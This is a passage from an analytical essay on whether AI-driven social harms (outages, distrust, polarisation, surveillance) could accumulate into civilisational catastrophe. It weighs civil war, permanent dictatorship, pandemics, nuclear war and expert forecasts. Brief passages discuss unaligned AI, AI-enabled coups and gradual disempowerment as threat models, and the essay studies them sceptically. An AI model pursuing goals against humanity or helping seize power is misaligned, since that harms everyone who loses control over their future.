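Clusters like this seem more surprising than they are because people notice them and forget the quiet weeks. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, cites figures from Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages. Americans sent it nearly 6 million reports in the week ending November 16, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. If major outages happened independently at the typical rate, the chance of at least one week in a year having four or more would be about 80 percent.

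The same influence can also contribute to separate failures that have different causes. AI has found many security flaws, and organizations are hurrying to fix them before hackers can exploit them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws. Hasty patching could make outages more frequent everywhere without one outage causing another or anyone planning them.

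L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the air traffic network, gave a more specific explanation for the grounding of flights. It said two types of router were incompatible and that replacing a copper telecom circuit with fiber had made the problem worse. The network flooded with messages. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the problem affected 17 of the country's 22 control centers for high-altitude traffic, and that flights resumed less than five hours after it began.

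Most of these explanations come from the organizations whose systems failed, and those organizations have reason to avoid embarrassment. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg he doubted that they were being fully candid or had fully investigated. His doubts are a good reason for independent investigations, but they aren't evidence of a common cause.

The grounding resembles the early stages of Kasirzadeh's model because a local fault spread across most of the country. But technicians contained the fault, and airlines recovered despite many canceled and delayed flights. The week's recoveries are as good evidence of resilience as its disruptions are of fragility, though someone who already believed the accumulative hypothesis might take the week as proof that society was becoming fragile.

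The public reaction gives a better idea of how distrust might amplify a shock. On the second day of Microsoft's outage, which by then had lasted over 12 hours, speculative posts nearly tripled. Suspected bots wrote about 30 percent of posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages, but their share of other posts was not much lower. During an outage at the software company Workday, for example, they wrote 34 percent of the conspiratorial posts and 27 percent of the others. Most of the speculation evidently came from people, or from bots that the detection software missed.

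*Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a viral rumor that the internet and banking system would shut down on November 17 and leave everyone's accounts empty. The shutdown didn't happen, but if enough people had believed the rumor and withdrawn their savings, they could have caused a bank run like the one in Merton's example. Sharing a frightening post takes much less conviction than emptying a bank account, so the number of posts is weak evidence of how close people came to panic.

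### Early warning signs

Kasirzadeh wants regulators to look for signs that harms are accumulating. Different bodies would monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She does not specify which signs they should look for or what level of damage would be critical.

One possible sign of rising fragility is slower recovery. Ecologists have found that some lakes and other ecosystems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. In the simple feedback model, harm also takes longer to die down as g rises. Regulators could therefore look for rising fragility before a disaster by tracking how long recovery from ordinary outages takes.

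They would need to compare similar events. A cyberattack takes longer to fix than a bad update, so average recovery times could rise because the mix of problems had changed. Several other measurements could help:

- how often a failure in one sector disrupts another
- how many hospitals, banks and utilities depend on the same AI model or supplier
- how much spare electricity, cash and medical capacity is available
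- how many people follow official instructions in an emergency, and how quickly false rumors fade
- how often rival governments share information about cyberattacks

Some of these are much easier to measure than others. An electricity company can record how long a blackout lasts, but a survey about trust may not predict how people will behave during one. People who tell a pollster that they distrust the government may still follow its instructions when their safety depends on it.

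Warnings are also easier to recognize afterward. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration told Congress that the problems behind the November grounding had begun as early as October 21, when a technician tried to install new equipment in Arkansas, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A complex network has many small faults that never lead to larger failures. Suppose a general breakdown happens in one year out of 500, and a warning system detects 90 percent of approaching breakdowns but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of normal years. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct, and people might ignore a correct alarm after several false ones.

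### Can the hypothesis be tested?

Nobody can test the whole hypothesis by waiting to see whether civilization collapses, and in its present form it fits almost any course of events. Kasirzadeh sets no timetable, so a believer can interpret calm years as hidden weakening and recoveries as temporary. Jedlička's account has a similar weakness because it allows for a successful backlash, a failed one or a long period with no backlash. He says researchers still need to specify when each mechanism would be decisive.

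The individual links are easier to test. Researchers could compare districts that lose power in the same storm to see whether those with less trust recover more slowly. They would have to account for wealth and the condition of local power lines, since poorer districts may have both less trust and worse equipment. They could also check whether two disruptions do more damage when they happen together than when they happen apart. If they don't, the harms only add up, and the hypothesis is much weaker.

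Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations, which could identify the most dangerous combinations of harms. But the results depend on how strong the designers assume the feedback is. A simulation will produce a collapse if they set g at 1.1, but not if they set it at 0.8. Researchers would first have to estimate these values from real events, then use them to predict other events.

Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that either is likely. The accumulative hypothesis would have stronger support if similar failures spread further and took longer to repair in places that rely more on AI, even after accounting for other differences. Evidence that failures stayed contained and recovery times held steady or shortened as AI use grew would count against the hypothesis.

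## Which lasting catastrophes could follow

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, an early attempt to connect AI's social effects with existential risk. The paper covers AI that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so they do not estimate AI's overall effect on risk.

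### From AI to existential risk in one diagram

The paper's central diagram has AI on the left, existential risks on the right, and arrows for the ways one could lead to the other. There are seven kinds of arrow:

| Kind of arrow | Where it starts | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Tension between states | Danger from AI with harmful goals, and neglect of other risks |
| Great-power war | Tension between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
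| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risk, and disinformation on social media |
| Carbon emissions | AI itself | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | States' power over citizens | Risk of a stable repressive regime |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Political decisions |
| Changed collective behavior | Social media | Political decisions, pandemics and environmental damage |

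Bad political decisions and neglect could make almost any danger harder to handle. For example, legislators who refuse to compromise with the other party may fail to pass a law on pandemics, and an arms race may use up money that could have gone to preventing pandemics.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively concluded that tension between states deserved the most research because it affects five of the six risks they consider, while surveillance affects only one. They called such comparisons speculative at best, because the arrows in their diagram don't show how strong each connection is. They cited an estimate that training one language model released about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the world releases more than 35 billion tonnes a year. AI's energy use has grown enormously since then, but that growth would not change the diagram.

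Counting arrows can even rank AI's effects in the wrong order. Suppose one effect increases five separate risks by half, and each risk was initially 0.01 percent per century. Together they rise by 0.025 percentage points. Another effect that increases a single 1 percent risk by only a tenth adds 0.1 percentage points, four times as much.

### How small yearly risks add up

If a disaster has a chance p of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is:

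1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the chance of a great-power war is 0.2 percent a year, and political division raises it to 0.3 percent. The chance of at least one such war in 30 years then rises from about 5.8 percent to 8.6 percent. If the division lasts only five years and the annual chance then returns to 0.2 percent, the 30-year chance is about 6.3 percent. A risk factor that people can reverse is therefore much less dangerous than one that lasts.

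In this invented example, the added risk also depends on which kind of disaster people mean. Suppose one such war in ten would cause a global collapse, in which government, trade and industry broke down across most of the world, and one collapse in ten would be permanent. The 30 years of division would then add 2.8 percentage points to the chance of war, 0.28 points to the chance of global collapse and 0.028 points, or about one in 3,600, to the chance of an existential catastrophe.

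The first of those increases alone would be reason to worry. If the war killed about 75 million people, as the Second World War did, an extra 2.8 percent chance of it would mean about 2 million more deaths on average.

### Civil war

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) conservatively estimates that civil wars directly killed 16.2 million people between 1945 and 1999, about five times the battle deaths in wars between states. AI could start a civil war by dividing people only if it made groups more hostile, the groups armed themselves and organized, and the government was unable to stop them.

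Some kinds of division do make civil conflict more likely, according to Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*. They studied 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 and measured ethnic polarization as:

P = ΣΣ nᵢ² nⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ is group i's share of the population, dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, and the sum covers every pair of groups in both orders. Squaring the share gives large groups extra weight. If all distances are 1, a country with two equal groups scores 0.25, while a more diverse country with ten equal groups scores only 0.09.

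An otherwise average country had about a 13 percent chance of conflict in a five-year period if it was at the 20th percentile of polarization, and a 29 percent chance if it was at the 80th. This counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. For wars with at least 1,000 deaths in a year, the chance rose from under 3 percent to a little under 10 percent.

Fearon and Laitin studied 161 countries and more than 120 civil wars and reached a different conclusion. Ethnically and religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war than other countries with similar incomes. Measures of grievance did not predict where wars would break out, but poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population did. Fearon and Laitin think poverty matters mainly because poor countries tend to have weak governments, whose police and soldiers cannot find rebels or drive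 villagers to join them by attacking indiscriminately. A small number of rebels can keep a guerrilla war going against such a government, even if the rest of the population is not especially hostile.

The two studies are partly compatible, because a diverse country is not necessarily polarized, Esteban and colleagues also counted much smaller conflicts, and both studies found more conflict in poorer countries. But they still disagree somewhat, because Fearon and Laitin considered countries with an ethnic majority and a sizable minority, which should be fairly polarized, and concluded that no particular ethnic makeup by itself made civil war more likely.

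Neither study measured the kind of division that AI might increase. Esteban and colleagues measured the distance between groups by how closely their languages are related, rather than by hostile attitudes, which might result from earlier fighting. A feed algorithm could make Democrats and Republicans hate each other without changing the size of any ethnic group or the history of its language. Countries can also stay peaceful despite a high polarization score. Canada scored higher than Nepal but had no conflict, while Nepal had 14 years of it.

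Research on party hostility mostly measures what people say about violence, and few people who express support for violence ever commit any. According to a War Prevention Initiative digest of one US study, Republicans with little aversion to Democrats had a 4 to 6 percent chance of expressing support for political violence, compared with 15 to 22 percent for those with strong aversion. Among Democrats, the figures were about 7 to 8 percent and 12 to 15 percent.

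In *When Polarization Turns Violent*, Kopstein (2026) studied mob violence, including pogroms in the Russian Empire, lynchings in the American South and Hindu-Muslim riots in India. He concluded that polarization turns deadly when people hate a rival group, fear that it will take over the country, and live under a state that has stopped protecting everyone equally. AI-made propaganda could increase the hatred and fear, but it would not by itself cause the state to stop protecting everyone equally.

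In a rich country, state failure is therefore the least likely step between social division and catastrophe. AI could even make it less likely, since surveillance helps a government find armed groups early. A split in the army is probably a greater danger than armed groups, because it can disable a government even if its police are excellent.

A civil war would also have to do damage far beyond one country to cause a global collapse. The most obvious way this could happen is if factions fought for control of nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three had sent them to Russia by the end of 1996, but armed factions might not give up such weapons as readily.

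### Permanent dictatorship

A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever end could be an existential catastrophe, even if it didn't kill most people. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect this danger to AI surveillance, which one researcher found in every major region of the world, under governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Private companies help it spread. By 2021, more than 2,000 US police departments had partnered with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company.

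It is a long way from doorbell cameras to a permanent world government. Past dictatorships have ended in several ways, and a permanent one would have to prevent them all:

| How dictatorships have ended | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and the successors change course | Spain after 1975 | Keep enforcing the dead ruler's instructions |
| Soldiers or other insiders take over | Portugal in 1974 | Replace them with loyal machines |
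| Crowds become too large to suppress | East Germany in 1989 | Find organizers before crowds form |
| Foreign armies win a war | Nazi Germany in 1945 | Help the regime defeat every rival |
| Economic failure leads to reforms that get out of control | The Soviet Union in 1991 | Run the economy well enough to avoid reform |

Making each of these less likely would not be enough to make a dictatorship permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of ending in any given year. It then has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. To last forever, it would have to keep reducing the yearly chance toward zero.

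North Korea shows how long a dictatorship can last even without advanced AI. One family has ruled it since 1948, through two successions, the loss of its Soviet ally and a severe famine. But the regime has never controlled more than a small part of the world, and South Koreans have built a rich democracy.

AI could give dictators a new way to keep their rules in force after they die. Human successors develop their own opinions, but a ruler could train AI systems to enforce a particular set of rules and then copy those systems exactly. The systems would still need electricity, repairs and new hardware, and someone would have to update them to deal with new problems. Nobody knows whether they would still enforce the original rules after centuries of such changes.

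The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that control would become worldwide. A regime that ruled only part of the world would have foreign rivals, and its people could see that others lived differently. Even a group that seized the most powerful country through an AI-enabled coup would then have to conquer or control the rest. If it succeeded, no foreign army would remain to defeat it, which is the best reason to think a world dictatorship could outlast all earlier ones. Gradual disempowerment, in which people everywhere lose influence to AI-run institutions, would not require conquest, but every country would have to fail to reverse it.

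### A failed response to another disaster

Division could also make a pandemic or another disaster worse by preventing people from cooperating against it. The most extensive evidence comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The study adjusted infection rates for factors governments cannot easily change, such as altitude, population density and the season, then looked at what else was associated with fewer infections.

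Infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted the government, and especially in those where people trusted one another. Countries with better official scores for pandemic preparedness or health care did not have lower rates. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9 percent of infections worldwide. Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3 percent (uncertainty interval 24.3 to 51.4 percent).

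Vaccination may be part of the explanation. Among richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people. The larger figure for trust in other people also makes sense if staying home is an assurance problem.

Bollyky and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to identify causes. They compared whole countries, so they could not tell whether the trusting people in each country were the ones who avoided infection. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more corruption and inequality. Because the researchers tested each factor separately, corruption could explain some of the apparent effect of trust. Trust had no clear connection with the share of infected people who died. About 61 percent of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

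The infection rates are also estimates, because every country missed some cases. The researchers tried to correct for this, but the quality of their data varied. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete records, which could make preparation look less useful than it was.

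Even so, a modest loss of cooperation could matter a great deal near a tipping point. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and a person who follows the rules infects 70 percent fewer. If a share c of infected people follow the rules, each case leads on average to this many new ones:

R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.7c)

If 90 percent of people comply, R is 0.925, and 100 new cases shrink to about 21 after 20 rounds of infection. If 80 percent comply, R is 1.1, and they grow to about 670. But if compliance fell from 50 to 40 percent, the epidemic would grow quickly at both levels. The effect of distrust therefore depends on how infectious the disease is and how well the rules work.

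Nobody has shown that AI has reduced trust enough to change how a country handles an epidemic, and even six months of redesigned feeds raised trust in other people only slightly. The link between a badly handled disaster and an existential one is weaker still. Covid-19 killed less than 1 percent of the world's population, so civilization would have survived even with far more infections. A much deadlier disease could threaten it, but people would then have a strong reason to stay home whatever they thought of the government.

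Distrust may do more damage before a disaster than during one, when the danger is still invisible and prevention costs money. But governments neglect such dangers for other reasons too. Ord gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Each country gains from the treaty whether or not it pays more, so countries would be tempted to free-ride even if everyone trusted one another.

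### War between states

Division within a country could help cause a war abroad. A leader might start a fight to unite the public, or might be unable to end a crisis that neither country wanted.

Political scientists call the first a diversionary war. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in April 1982, days after large protests against its rule. Crowds filled the streets to cheer the invasion. Britain retook the islands in June. The defeat discredited the government, and Argentina returned to democracy the next year.

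Such wars seem to be less common than the theory suggests. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2003 that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Taylor Fravel found that China's leaders had often compromised in territorial disputes when they faced unrest at home, because they needed their neighbors' cooperation. He later questioned whether domestic trouble explained even the Falklands invasion. A leader in trouble has good reason to avoid a war, since losing it could end their rule, and starting one with another nuclear power to gain popularity would be extremely dangerous.

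Failed communication in a crisis is a more plausible route. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, one of the Soviet leader's most important messages took about 12 hours to reach Washington, and the two countries set up a direct line the following year. But a fast connection only helps if both sides are willing to talk, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

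False information can also reach people who control nuclear weapons. In December 2016, Pakistan's defense minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry replied that the story was false, and nothing came of it. That story was a crude fake on an obscure website, but someone could use AI to make a convincing recording of an order to attack. If it appeared during a real crisis, officials might have only minutes to check it.

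A divided public makes it harder for leaders to back down, because opponents may call any compromise a surrender. But it can also restrain a leader who wants to fight, if half the country would refuse to support a war. The weakest step in the argument is therefore the claim that hostility at home makes the leaders of powerful countries more likely to fight each other. An AI arms race could increase the danger of war more directly, even if both countries were united.

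A nuclear war could cause a global collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and they consider extinction possible. But Ord knows of no proven way that such a war would lead to extinction.

### Could the world recover from a collapse?

Societies have often recovered from terrible losses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century, and Europe's population is now many times larger than it was before the plague. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that none was as closely connected to the rest of the world as today's societies, citing Covid-19 as an example.

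This makes a global collapse more plausible, and it may also make recovery harder. Survivors of a local collapse can trade with places that still function, learn from them or move there, but a worldwide collapse might leave no such places. Kasirzadeh's reply does not show that the collapse would be permanent, though. Covid-19 itself is an awkward example, because the world economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2020 but was larger than before the pandemic by the end of 2021. The connections that spread the virus also helped countries share research data and vaccines.

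A disaster that killed 99 percent of the world's 8 billion people would leave 80 million, which might be enough to start again. If the population then grew at 0.5 percent a year, it would return to 8 billion after about 920 years, a short time compared with the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed. The survivors would have books, tools and plenty of scrap metal. But earlier generations have already used up much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach, and regaining its numbers would not guarantee humanity a free or decent society.

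Anyone arguing that a collapse would be irreversible has to identify what would stop the survivors from rebuilding, such as a ruined climate, a disease that never goes away, or a regime or AI system that keeps them powerless. Kasirzadeh identifies no such obstacle in her "perfect storm" scenario. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the catastrophe need not be existential. That version needs much less evidence and would support her case for watching how harms combine almost as well.

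### What experts estimate

The best-known estimates of existential risk do not give a separate figure for the risk from AI dividing people. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with humanity's, at about one in ten over the next hundred years. This was his personal judgment after studying the arguments, not the result of a model or a survey. Because it covers a different danger, it is of little use for estimating the risk from AI-driven civil war or distrust.

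In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to make forecasts, debate them in teams over several months and then revise them. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. These figures cover every cause, not only AI, but leave out a permanent dictatorship in which most people survive.

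Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the experts expected about three in ten such catastrophes to end in extinction, while the superforecasters expected about one in nine. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed about how likely humanity is to survive a catastrophe, as well as how likely it is to avoid one. Months of debate did little to narrow these disagreements.
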